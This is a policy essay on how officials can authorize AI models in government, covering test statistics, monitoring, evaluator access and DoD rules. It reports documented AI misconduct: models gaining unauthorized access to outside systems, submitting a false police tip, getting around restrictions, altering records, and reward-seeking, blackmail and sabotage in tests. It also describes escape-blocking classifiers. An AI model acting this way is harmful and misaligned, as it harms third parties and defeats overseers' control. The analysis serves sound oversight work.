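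Hot gas kept damaging the seals. Engineers calculated that it could erode at most 0.090 inches of an O-ring, and a laboratory test showed that one would still hold after losing 0.095 inches. In April 1985 a seal on another booster joint lost 0.171 inches and never sealed. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project, responded with a launch constraint, a formal ban on flying until someone had resolved the problem or justified going ahead. He then waived it for every later flight. The commission counted six waivers in a row and found that the two highest levels of shuttle management apparently didn't know the constraint existed.

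Challenger launched on January 28, 1986, with its joints at 31 degrees Fahrenheit, colder than on any earlier flight, and broke up, killing its crew of seven. The night before, managers had compared temperatures only for flights with damaged seals and had seen no pattern. If they had included the undamaged flights, they would have seen damage on all four flights at 63 degrees or below and on only three of the twenty at 66 degrees or above.

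Commission member Richard Feynman compared the repeated approvals to Russian roulette, because each safe return made the next launch look less dangerous. In *System Effects*, the sociologist Vaughan calls this process the normalization of deviance. Engineers saw damage on one flight and little or none on the next, which suggested they had fixed the problem. Later the damage became so regular that it seemed to confirm their predictions. NASA's formal reviews didn't correct the mistake, because senior reviewers depended on the project's own analysis. In one case, an 18-page briefing included concerns about cold, but the top review received a single-page version that didn't mention temperature.

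Vaughan disagrees with the commission about blame. Her 1996 book, *The Challenger Launch Decision*, attributes the accident to mistake rather than misconduct. If she is right, honest officials who follow every rule can still come to see a warning sign as normal, so an agency can't rely on their good character to prevent this.

An AI authorization could drift in the same way. Suppose an official accepts an assistant that produces flawed summaries 2 percent of the time. By the first renewal the rate is 3 percent, but nothing serious has happened, so the official accepts 3 percent as the new baseline. A year later, 4 percent looks like a small change. Similarly, staff might investigate an agent's first unexplained action but label the tenth "known behavior". Keeping the original limit on every renewal would make the drift visible, as would a rule that the absence of an accident doesn't count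 as new evidence of safety.

The Challenger astronauts bore the risk without knowing about it. John Young, chief of the Astronaut Office, later called the O-ring "the secret seal". After the accident, NASA included astronauts in the final review and had them sign the authorization to launch, which made the decision more legitimate. But in 2003 foam debris, another defect NASA had come to accept, destroyed Columbia. Having the people at risk sign doesn't help much if they rely on the same mistaken analysis as everyone else.

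### The moral crumple zone

A signature can also put the blame on someone who could have done little to prevent the harm. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares such a person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash, except that the car's protects the driver while the moral one protects the technological system at the expense of the nearest human operator.

Elish's main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away, but the operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. The control room had no direct gauge of the cooling water, so the operators relied on readings from another tank, which stayed full. The plant's managers had also tolerated a recurring fault in the filters and let workers cut corners on valve tests. But early headlines blamed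 human error. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but argues that focusing on them hid the role of designers, managers and regulators.

The operator of the invented targeting aid is in a similar position. The authorization package might list "a human reviews every mark" as a safeguard. If the operator then approves a mark on a civilian truck at the end of a long shift, that safeguard makes the operator the person to blame and draws attention away from the program office's assumption that the operator would be alert.

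The idea of a crumple zone fits an authorizing official less well. The official didn't train the model and may know little about how the developer trained it, but could have demanded tests, limited the agent's access or refused authorization. Thompson would hold the official responsible for failing to do those things, though legal liability is a separate question. An official is closer to a crumple zone when the vendor withholds the evidence, superiors have made it hard to refuse, and everyone else later blames the official for signing.

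### Replies to the argument

One reply is that officials already accept flaws nobody has found. Every server contains some, yet few people think an ordinary ATO is meaningless. Knight offers some support for this reply with the example of underwriters who insured very unusual events. They had almost no data, but their premiums still covered their losses because good and bad judgments offset each other across many policies. An official who authorizes a hundred systems might hope that their own judgments will offset each other too.

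The reply is enough to reject any demand for complete knowledge, but it depends on the failures being independent and on no single failure outweighing the rest. Those conditions are not met if every copy of a model shares a fault or if no one can contain a failure. The reply works well when the agency has limited what the model can do. If the maintenance agent can only close requests at one depot, and staff can reopen them, the official knows the worst plausible result without knowing how likely the agent is to misbehave or why. An official trained in access controls can also judge well whether that limit will hold. The agent with access to the shared software library has no comparable limit.

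Defenders of authorization also point out that elected governments routinely delegate decisions about risk. Congress makes the law, agency heads appoint officials, and voters can replace the people at the top. Nobody asks each resident near a military airfield to consent to the risk of a crash. Since Hansson himself rejects individual consent as unworkable, delegation can give officials standing to accept risk on others' behalf in many ordinary cases.

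But Congress can give an official the authority to decide without giving the official any understanding of the model. Congress also may not represent everyone who bears the risk. The driver of a truck that the targeting aid mistakes for a launcher probably has no vote in American elections, and it would be hard to show that the aid is part of a system that benefits the driver. Any justification would have to come from elsewhere, such as the law of war. A general duty to secure information systems is also a weak basis for saying that the public has agreed, through its representatives, to the risk of a failure that could spread across agencies or borders.

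The most important reply in practice is that if the agency refuses to name a signer but runs the model anyway, the risk remains and nobody is responsible for it. The philosophers Braham and van Hees call it a "responsibility void" when several people together produce an outcome for which none of them is responsible. Thompson criticizes the commission on the September 11 attacks for declining to assign individual blame, partly because its report then gave little guidance on whose job needed to change.

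Someone who holds the fourth view can agree and still object to the word "accept". An agency could name a person to watch the agent, give that person the power to stop it, and hold them accountable for failing to act, without claiming that they understand every way it could go wrong. Thompson similarly recommends that large organizations name overseers in advance who are both independent and well informed. He warns that these two qualities conflict, because the best information often comes from close colleagues. He also thinks the job needs new offices, not just another duty for existing staff, so changing the title on the authorizing official's form would not be enough.

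The short test authorization that NIST already allows would be a suitable start for a poorly understood agent, because the agency would have to produce new evidence about the agent's behavior before relying on it. NASA declared the shuttle operational after only four test flights, while it was still experimental, and this made it easier to accept damage that had become familiar.

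## Whether behavioral risk can be measured well enough to accept

NASA could learn very little about the shuttle's failure rate from four safe test flights. A spacecraft with a 50% chance of destruction on each flight would still survive all four one time in sixteen. An official who reads that an AI model passed all its tests has the same problem, though with more tests. Passing them all is evidence against a high failure rate, but the actual rate may still be too high for the job.

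### How much a clean record supports

Suppose a model fails with probability p on each use, and testers run n trials. The chance that every trial goes well is (1 − p)^n. If the testers see no failures, they can ask how high p could be before a clean run became implausible, which by convention means a chance of less than 5 percent. The borderline value of p satisfies

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so n × p is about 3. After n trials without a failure, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

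| Clean trials | Highest failure rate still plausible | Failures that rate would cause at 100,000 uses a day |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.6 percent | 600 a day |
| 3,000 | 0.1 percent | 100 a day |
| 30,000 | 0.01 percent | 10 a day |
| 3,000,000 | One in a million | One every ten days |

A model that passes 3,000 trials may never fail at all, so the bound is not an estimate of its failure rate. The trials just give the official no evidence that the model fails less than once in a thousand uses. Evidence of a lower rate requires more trials. At ten minutes a case, the pace of the logistics office's test, three million trials would take one employee about 250 years. Software can grade answers much faster, but its mistakes also affect the bound. If the grader detects only a fraction d of the failures, the bound rises to 3/(n × d), so missing half the failures doubles the bound.

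Under the 5 percent convention, a model with a failure rate right at the bound also has a one in twenty chance of passing by luck. If a team submits five such versions, the chance that at least one passes is about 23 percent, so an official should ask how many versions failed before the one in the package.

The rule assumes that the trials resemble real use. Suppose 1 percent of a depot's repair requests are handwritten and the test included only typed ones. A model that fails on all handwriting could pass all 3,000 trials and then fail ten times as often in use as the bound allows.

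The bound also assumes the trials are independent. Testers who write 100 requests and run each one 30 times have 3,000 trials, but a model that handles a request correctly once will probably do so again. In the worst case, the testers have learned no more than they would from 100 trials, and the bound is 3 percent.

The rule also fails for adversaries, because they do not pick their requests at random. If one request in a million gets past a model's safeguards, ordinary users will rarely find it. Someone with software that tries 100,000 variations a day would find it in about ten days by guessing at random, and sooner by learning from near misses. After that, the request may work every time, and whoever found it can share it.

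### Counting model errors

Model error is the easiest behavioral risk to measure because an office can count mistakes on past work, as the logistics office did. The average error rate can still hide large differences between cases.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 simple questions, such as how many of the mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions formed 136 families of four close variants, and each model answered every question six times. The five best models got 96 to 98 percent right on a single try. The paper used the six answers to calculate how often a model would answer all four variants correctly four times each, or sixteen correct answers in a row. The same five models averaged 85.8 percent on that measure. Small differences between models on a single try also grew. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed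 the leader, GPT-6.2 Astra, by 6.6 points on one try and by 29.4 points on sixteen in a row.

GPT-6.2 Astra scored 97.8 percent on a single try, but it got all sixteen answers right only 92.4 percent of the time. Some of that drop is expected because each additional answer is another chance to make a mistake. If the mistakes had fallen at random, the model would have gotten all sixteen right only about 70 percent of the time. The drop was smaller because the model tended to get a given question right every time or wrong every time.

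An office that knows only the average error rate can't tell whether the errors are spread across contractors or concentrated on a few. A 2 percent rate could mean that every contractor has a small chance of a bad summary each month. It could also mean that the model misreads the reports of one contractor in fifty, who then goes unpaid month after month. Running the model again as a check would help in the first case but not in the second. Using a different model might not help either. In one test, 15 of 18 models failed the same question, though they rarely failed its three variants.

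Each model gave 3,264 answers, but Kelly and colleagues calculated the uncertainty in the family scores from the 136 families, because answers within a family are not independent. A model that solved every family at least once scored 100 percent, with a lower bound of 97.3 percent. The rule of three gives a similar lower bound, 97.8 percent, for 136 trials without a failure.

No agency should copy these error rates into an authorization package, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had already failed. Models should make fewer errors on everyday office work. People also made mistakes. With one attempt and no calculator, they answered 90.8 percent of the original questions correctly, a lower score than the best models achieved. An official who hears that an assistant misreads 2 percent of reports should therefore ask what percentage the staff misread without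 it.

The comparison with people changes when questions include images. About 73 percent of the models' wrong answers came from misperceiving an image, often by miscounting objects or misjudging a position, whereas people did best on the visual questions. The top nine models completed 83 to 97 percent of the text families without a mistake, but only 64 to 89 percent of those with images. An error rate measured on typed inspection reports is therefore a poor guide to the error rate of the targeting aid, which works from drone video.

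### Putting a figure on misuse

An agency can estimate how often its own staff misuse a model if it also measures how much misuse its reviewers catch. Suppose a security team plants 50 improper searches in the logs and the reviewers find 30 of them, or 60 percent. If the reviewers also find 12 real improper searches in the same month, the true number is probably around 20. This estimate assumes that real offenders hide their tracks no better than the security team did, which probably overstates the share of real misuse that reviewers catch.

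Testers can measure how much effort it takes a determined outsider to misuse a model more easily than they can measure how often such attempts will succeed. They can record how many hours a skilled team needs to make the model help with something forbidden. If the team gets nowhere in 200 hours, a casual user will probably fail too. To turn that result into a probability, testers would need to know how many people will try, how skilled those people are and how long they will keep trying.

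Developers' records of real cases also help an assessor score impact. In a threat report on cases from December 2025 to August 2026, Anthropic (2026) described people it had caught abusing its models and tried to judge how much the models had added to the speed, scale and depth of the harm. The records include only the abusers the company caught, so the likelihood score will rest partly on judgment.

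### Why misalignment rates vary so much

Misalignment seldom shows up in a sample of ordinary work, so researchers stage situations designed to elicit misbehavior or search records of past runs for signs of it. The two methods can give very different figures.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access. The model ran without the cyber safeguards used on generally released models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations in 9 of 43 runs. That is 21 percent, but because the sample is small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 11 to 35 percent.

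Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports a search of roughly 481 million transcripts (records of what a model did in a run). The search found four incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to outsiders' systems, or about one per 120 million transcripts. Most of those transcripts presumably gave the model no opportunity to break into anything, so the rate is a poor measure of how often models break in when they can. Anthropic considers such behavior unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling the model to conduct a cyberattack.

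Neither figure is the rate for an agent that closes repair requests. To estimate that rate, the official would need many runs that resembled the agent's job, including the rare situations in which cheating would benefit the agent. The agency may not know what those situations are.

A rate can also depend on what the model believes. Developers train many models by using automated graders to score their work, and a model may learn to aim for a high score instead of what its developers want. Both aims usually lead to the same behavior. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to tell these aims apart, using versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training.

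Researchers made two copies of a model version and trained each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty. The other set reversed those preferences. Each copy then faced coding tasks that it could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest. A version from late in training broke the promise 87 percent of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9 percent if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40 and 24 percent. Each figure comes from about 300 trials, so chance can't explain the late version's gap.

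These percentages don't apply to the o3 that OpenAI released, which had safety training, but they show how a correct measurement can mislead. An official who saw only the 9 percent would have an accurate figure for a model that believes it benefits from honesty, but an ordinary test report doesn't record that belief. Models may also behave differently when they recognize a test.

Training can make behavioral risk harder to measure by improving a model's test score more than its conduct. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments on Claude Sonnet 4, which sometimes resorted to blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime in fictional dilemmas. Its average rate of such behavior across three tests was 22 percent. Training on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting very similar temptations lowered the rate only to 15 percent. Examples in which the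 AI also reasoned about its values lowered it to about 3 percent, and a larger set of those examples lowered it to about 1 percent.

The researchers then tried training on examples in which a user faces the dilemma and the AI gives advice. These looked much less like the test but worked as well with one twenty-eighth as much text. The model trained on them also did best on a separate automated audit of its behavior, whereas training on near-copies of the test had not reduced misalignment in such audits. Documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave), together with stories of AIs behaving well, also helped in unfamiliar situations, and in one experiment cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent.

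Two models could therefore both score about 1 percent and present quite different risks. For example, training on near-copies of the test brought the blackmail rate of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, close to zero, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from that training. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much. An official can't inspect the training data, but can ask the developer whether it contained anything resembling the test, and should give the score little weight if it did.

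A low blackmail rate is weak evidence about other misconduct. Anthropic has since published case studies of agents that altered records or hid a change to code. Altering records is close to what the maintenance agent does when it marks a repair as complete. Even a developer with full access may be able to offer only an argument about the most serious outcomes. In a 2025 pilot risk report, Anthropic argued in prose that its models from that summer posed no significant risk of sabotage leading to catastrophe.

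### How long a failure can go unnoticed

Each of these rates depends on someone noticing the failures. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts incidents into four groups: Claude models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, reached data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits in a web tool. Some of the sites belonged to federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal.

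One of the forms belonged to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic had set Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out tasks on randomly chosen web pages, and on July 18, 2026, it reached a page about an unsolved murder. It submitted a tip saying it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the site gave none. Anthropic found the tip in its own test logs on September 28, 72 days later, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police learned of the tip from Anthropic on October 7. Their website had marked it as spam, so no investigator had acted on it.

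Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts for break-ins and reported three incidents in July. The search had missed a set of runs with internet access, and in August the company found a fourth incident among those runs, dating from January.

Delays in discovering failures make recent months look cleaner than they were. If failures typically take ten weeks to come to light, a three-month pilot without a known failure is good evidence only about its first three weeks or so. An official applying the rule of three to a pilot should leave out uses too recent for anyone to have found a problem.

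Systematic monitoring shortens the delay and can produce usable figures. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's safety findings on its Claude Mythos Preview model, reports attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01 percent of completions (individual outputs). At 100,000 completions a day, a rate just below that limit would still mean nearly ten attempts a day, plus any the monitor missed.

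### What a model update does to earlier evidence

All of this evidence is about one version of a model. A system used 100,000 times a day takes 30 days to reach three million uses. By then its users may have moved to a newer version, because the Defense Department wants to be able to field models within 30 days of their release.

An earlier version's record is still useful evidence, because successive versions often share training methods and many behaviors. Developers also rely on this similarity. SOFX, a news site, reported that Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 "very low but not negligible", and that much of its confidence came from the model's continuity with earlier ones that had been widely used without showing signs of intentional misbehavior.

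But the old version's record can't test the assumption that the updated version will behave the same way. Suppose an official sees one chance in twenty that an update has introduced a serious fault. Three million clean uses of the old version don't lower that estimate, because the old version didn't have the fault. Only trials of the new version can lower it, and 3,000 clean trials would support a limit of one failure in a thousand uses, but not one in a million.

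Newer versions are often better, but not always in every setting. When Kelly and colleagues let models reason at the highest effort available, GPT-6.2 Astra passed 92.4 percent of the question families and the older GPT-6 Astra passed 83.4 percent. At low effort, the newer model scored lower, at 74.3 percent against 80.9, although chance could account for that gap. Results from the high setting would therefore be of little use to an office that chose the low one to save money. Changing a model's settings can invalidate earlier evidence, just as changing its version can.

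An agency may not notice when a vendor replaces a model. Google retired Gemini 3.5 Flash and redirected requests for it to Gemini 3.6 Flash before Kelly and colleagues began their final evaluation, so they left the older model out. If a vendor redirected an agency's requests this way, the agency would be running a model its official had never considered, possibly without having changed its own software.

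A model update can also make evidence about how well staff catch errors out of date. The logistics office's staff caught 8 of 10 flawed summaries, but the old version wrote those summaries. If the old version tended to drop whole paragraphs and the new one misquotes part numbers, the staff could catch far fewer errors even if the error rate stays at 2 percent. The office can check for this by running the same 500 reports through both versions and reading the summaries that differ. If each version produces ten flaws but the flaws are different, the office should test its staff again.

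### Limiting the harm when the failure rate is unknown

Despite these difficulties, an official may still have enough evidence to accept behavioral risk when the possible harm is limited. For the maintenance agent confined to one depot, the official knows the worst plausible result without knowing the failure rate. More generally, the total harm can't exceed the most damage one action can do multiplied by the number of actions the model can take before somebody stops it. An agency can limit the damage per action through permissions and the number of actions through review and monitoring. Permissions are also more likely than test results to remain valid after an update, because they lie outside the model.

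This approach works well for the logistics assistant, whose summaries an employee samples once a month. If a new version got every summary wrong and the staff caught none of the errors, the office would have 1,000 bad summaries before the next check. That would be disruptive, but the authorization's conditions limit the assistant to work whose mistakes the office can correct. Checking 25 summaries a week instead of 100 a month would take the same staff time and reduce the worst case to about 250 bad summaries.

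The error rate still matters in deciding whether the assistant is worth having. Limits on permissions help less when the output informs an irreversible decision, because an assistant that cannot approve or send anything can still mislead the person who does.

Agents are harder, partly because no one reads their work before it takes effect. Suppose the maintenance agent closes 200 requests a week, five of them without a repair, and a mechanic inspects 20 at random. The mechanic has about a 41 percent chance each week of finding at least one false closure. On average, the mechanic will take about two and a half weeks to find the first one, and by then the agent will have falsely closed about 12 requests. That many false closures may be tolerable for office chairs but not for brakes. The agency can bar the agent from handling requests about brakes and cap the number of closures a day so that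 a sudden change in behavior can't clear the backlog overnight.

These limits hold only if software enforces them. Anthropic had told the model that sent the police tip never to log in, enter personal data, make purchases or submit anything destructive. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the instructions did not rule out submitting forms. A tool that could read pages but not submit anything would have stopped the tip, however the model understood its instructions. Even enforced limits need retesting with each more capable model, because in several of Anthropic's October cases models found a way around a restriction.

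Monitoring can also stop harm before it happens. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier, a program that sorts actions into allowed and suspect, for the company's test environments. When the classifier detects an escape attempt, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

A blocker of this kind greatly reduces the number of trials needed. Suppose an agent completes 3,000 trials without a failure, which supports a failure rate of at most about one in a thousand. Testers then plant 300 forbidden actions, and the blocker stops them all, which supports a miss rate of at most about one in a hundred. Together, these results support a rate of at most about one unblocked failure in 100,000 uses, with at least 90 percent confidence. Showing the same limit by testing the agent alone, at 95 percent confidence, would take 300,000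 trials without a failure.

The multiplication is valid only if the blocker catches the agent's real failures as reliably as the planted ones, and if no single mistake can disable both the agent's restraint and the barrier around it. Such a mistake led to Anthropic's four break-ins. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a setup error had connected the exercises to the real internet, which both removed the barrier and made the instructions false.

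The agent that can edit a shared software library is the hardest case for this approach. One action can affect a dozen agencies, so a cap on the number of actions hardly limits the harm. The agency could restore a limit by holding each change in a single test system for a week, then having a person release it to the others. If changes install everywhere at once, the harm occurs before any inspector draws a sample, and the official again needs evidence of an extremely low failure rate. That evidence could take millions of trials to collect and might no longer apply after the next update.

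## Whether officials get the information they need and can refuse

An official can act on a failure rate only if somebody measures it and reports it, and for a commercial frontier model, several organizations hold the evidence. Suppose the depot wants to run its maintenance agent on such a model. The developer knows how it trained the model and how often the model misbehaved in its own tests. A second company may run the platform that connects the depot to the model. Central Command, for example, used Claude through Palantir's Maven Smart System, according to Kane and Chaudhry. Only the depot knows what its repair requests look like. The authorizing official sees only what the agent's owner has gathered from all three.

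### What a signer sees for a commercial model

Most of the depot's authorization package would describe the system around the model, covering logins, encryption and backups in detail. An application built for a platform that the government has already authorized can inherit more than 80 percent of its security controls from that platform, according to Carroll. Under Defense Department guidance, the package should also include the model's test results, but a team that ran few behavioral tests will have few to include.

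A developer's system card, a public report on a model's abilities, safeguards and test results, could fill part of the gap. The RMF doesn't require anyone to attach it, although the official can always ask for it. The card describes the model as the company tested it, so its results may not apply if the government's version has different filters or instructions. Developers also leave things out. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as details of training, is commercially sensitive.

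The government tests some models itself before release. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that gives the government access to top models up to 30 days early, according to an October analysis in Lawfare. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. It isn't publicly known whether any of the test results reach authorizing officials.

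That leaves the mission owner's own trials, such as running the agent on a few hundred old repair requests. The Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024) sets procedures for more formal trials, namely operational tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. The Department of Defense (2025) warns in a guidebook for testers that comprehensive testing is "no longer feasible for many AI components", partly because small changes in the input can change a model's output.

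| Source of evidence | Who holds it | Must anyone give it to the official? | What may be missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorization package | System's owner | Yes, under the RMF | Behavioral tests nobody ran; details the vendor won't share |
| System card | Developer, which publishes it | No, but the official can ask | Sensitive details; results for the government's version |
| Outside evaluator's report | Evaluator and developer; the public gets an edited version | No, but the official can ask | Whatever the developer redacts |
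| Government pre-release test | Testing agency and developer | Not publicly known | Possibly all of it, if the results are classified or confidential |
| Mission owner's trials | Mission owner | Defense Department guidance calls for it | Rare failures; classified results, for anyone without clearance |

The mission owner's trials are the only source in the table that covers the depot's actual job, but they are too small to reveal rare failures. Developers and outside evaluators are more likely to find those failures but know almost nothing about repair requests. An official deciding on the agent would want both kinds of evidence, but the rules favor only the trial results for inclusion in the package.

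Classification can also make the trials harder to run. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) reports that, in a Government Accountability Office (GAO) survey, a Marine Corps respondent said the department's Responsible AI tools weren't available in the classified environment. An Air Force respondent said companies' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or characteristics. Some of the secrecy has little to do with how sensitive the information is. Carroll found offices that kept unclassified authorization documents only on classified networks, and others that put handling restrictions on blank templates.

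### Evaluators inside the companies

Two developers recently gave outsiders much more access. On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, would get access similar to an employee's, including company laptops and internal tools. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, and it can require redactions only in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data and details of a model's architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

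In mid-November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four embedded assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Even a short delay could matter to an authorizing official, given the Defense Department's 30-day target for new models.

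Redaction can remove much of a report's evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. For that assessment, Anthropic could redact any nonpublic information, a broader right than the October 15 terms allow. METR could share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster.

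METR also writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers of the public version have to trust METR's judgment where another expert might have read the evidence differently. The report is still worth considering because METR had the right to disclose whether its findings depended significantly on redacted material, and a reader who knows this can decide how much to rely on the findings.

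Evaluators can also tell officials where they disagree with the developer, which the developer's own report wouldn't show. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on a private version of the company's August report. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

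None of this would help the depot much with false closures. Evaluators look for dangers that could affect the whole world, and they could correctly find that a catastrophe is unlikely even if the depot's agent marks one repair in forty as complete when nobody has touched it. Their reports would matter more for the agent that can edit a shared software library, because the official needs to know whether the model might behave differently in rare situations.

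### The record required for AI-written software

The Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), an instruction signed on August 31 and effective on September 8, requires software teams to keep a record of the AI models, versions and significant datasets "used to generate or test software". Teams add this record to the software's evidence package, alongside the bill of materials.

The record covers AI tools used to make software. If a contractor used one model to write the depot's scheduling program and another to test it, the record would list both. If the first model was later found to put a subtle flaw into its code, the department could find every program the model had helped write. But the official couldn't learn from the record how the maintenance agent behaves, because the agent closes repair requests and doesn't write or test code.

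Another paragraph, headed "Reliable AI", may go further. In it, the Department of War requires its components to assess the risk of "each AI-enabled capability" in its particular use, set measurable performance benchmarks, check before deployment that the capability meets them, and keep monitoring them. Read literally, this covers the maintenance agent and would require the depot to measure something like the rate of false closures, which DoD's earlier guidance only recommended. However, the paragraph is in a section titled "AI in Software Development", so a program office could argue that it applies only to coding tools.

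The Department of War's instruction also does not clearly require anyone to give the official the benchmark results. It makes evidence about software security and the supply chain a "required input to risk management processes", but has no such requirement for the benchmarks. Vendors must report critical or actively exploited vulnerabilities within a set time. However, a model's tendency to invent part numbers could be critical to a depot without being a vulnerability in the usual sense, so vendors might not have to report it.

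Contracts could close some of these gaps if buyers know what to ask for before signing. Buyers have struggled with this even in ordinary security. Carroll cites a 2021 GAO review in which three of five weapons programs had no cybersecurity process requirements in their contracts at award, and relied on phrases such as "comply with the RMF". GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) recommends that agencies collect lessons from their AI purchases and apply them to later ones. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, reports that in October the Pentagon gave its buyers guidance on AI contracts, meant to support President Trump's directives on "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". Truth-seeking concerns what a model says, so those contracts might yield some useful tests. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*,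 reports that the bill would go further and have the secretary create reporting requirements for large AI contractors.

### Whether the official can judge the evidence

A complete package is of little use if the authorizing official has no time to read it. Carroll writes that one official, often a general or a civilian of similar rank, may have a handful of staff and be responsible for hundreds of systems. An official with 300 systems on one-year authorizations would have to make more than one decision every working day. Three-year authorizations would reduce that to about two a week, but each decision would have to remain sound for three years.

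Carroll says officials in this position often treat familiar, complete paperwork as a sign that a program is careful, so a package that "looks right" is easier to get approved, whatever the system's actual security. The assessments behind the packages range from an approval over the phone to a physical audit. When assessors lack the expertise, the result is what Carroll calls "compliance theater", in which staff complete a checklist without identifying the risks. A package for an AI model could easily look right, because most of its pages would cover the cloud service rather than the model.

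The department's Responsible AI program was supposed to give authorizing officials some of the specialist expertise. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (October 14, 2026), the Chief Digital and AI Office provides guidance, and the military services and defense agencies carry it out. The office reported directly to the deputy secretary until August 2025, when the department made it report to the under secretary for research and engineering, who also runs the Barrier Removal Board.

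The program's main council didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025. It still has no charter, and GAO considers it at risk of lapsing again. Officials from four parts of the department told GAO they had problems during the gap that collaboration would have helped with. As of April 2026, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan for Responsible AI were incomplete. The office is unlikely to fill its seven empty posts while the department restructures it. The department agreed with GAO's two recommendations, to write a charter for the council and to address the office's staffing.

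GAO's survey gives a rough idea of what programs know about their own AI. GAO asked ten parts of the department about one use of AI each. Four had not identified the operational risks, and three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the system's outputs after deployment, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases*. A program office can't give an official information it doesn't have. GAO cautions that the ten cases don't represent the 378 or more in the department. It did the survey in the summer of 2025, so the January 2026 push for speed can't explain the gaps.

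Officials also need to know whether the safeguards in the package will remain in place after they sign, especially when the main safeguard is a person who checks the output. At a conference in October, an Agriculture Department security lead called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" after staff cuts (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). The security lead wanted agents to have minimal privileges instead, which is a reasonable substitute for some tasks. But an official who had accepted a 2 percent error rate because staff would catch most of the errors would need to be told if those staff left.

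### Too cautious, or too ready to sign

Critics of authorization complain that officials refuse or delay too much, and also that they sign almost anything. These complaints seem to contradict each other.

Carroll's *Outpaced* is the fullest recent case for the first complaint. It is a qualitative study based on government documents, testimony, news reports and the accounts of authorizing officials, program managers and contractors. Carroll found no public or internal benchmarks for how long authorizations take. The study therefore can't measure how much any single cause contributes to the delay, and its chart of where the time goes is illustrative. The nearest thing to a measurement is a cybersecurity firm's internal survey of 20 projects, some of which took up to 36 months.

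The argument about incentives is still persuasive. FISMA makes officials answer for breaches but not for late delivery, and Carroll finds no way to hold them accountable for the consequences of a delay.

Slow authorization can do serious harm. A former intelligence officer told Carroll of a firm belief that "software was the reason that a bunch of civilians had died", while fixes for known problems sat waiting for an ATO. This is one person's account, and it doesn't establish that the fixes would have saved anyone. An Amazon Web Services employee said that slow authorization keeps the company from giving government customers its more secure designs. Delay could do similar harm with AI models if an office has to keep using an error-prone version while a better one waits for approval.

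The same study provides some of the evidence for rubber-stamping. Officials are so scarce that programs go "authorizing official shopping", looking for anyone with the authority and time to take them on. The department has no central directory of officials, and each official sets different requirements, so programs have a reason to seek out those with a reputation for requiring less. The phone approvals and the reliance on familiar paperwork also suggest rubber-stamping.

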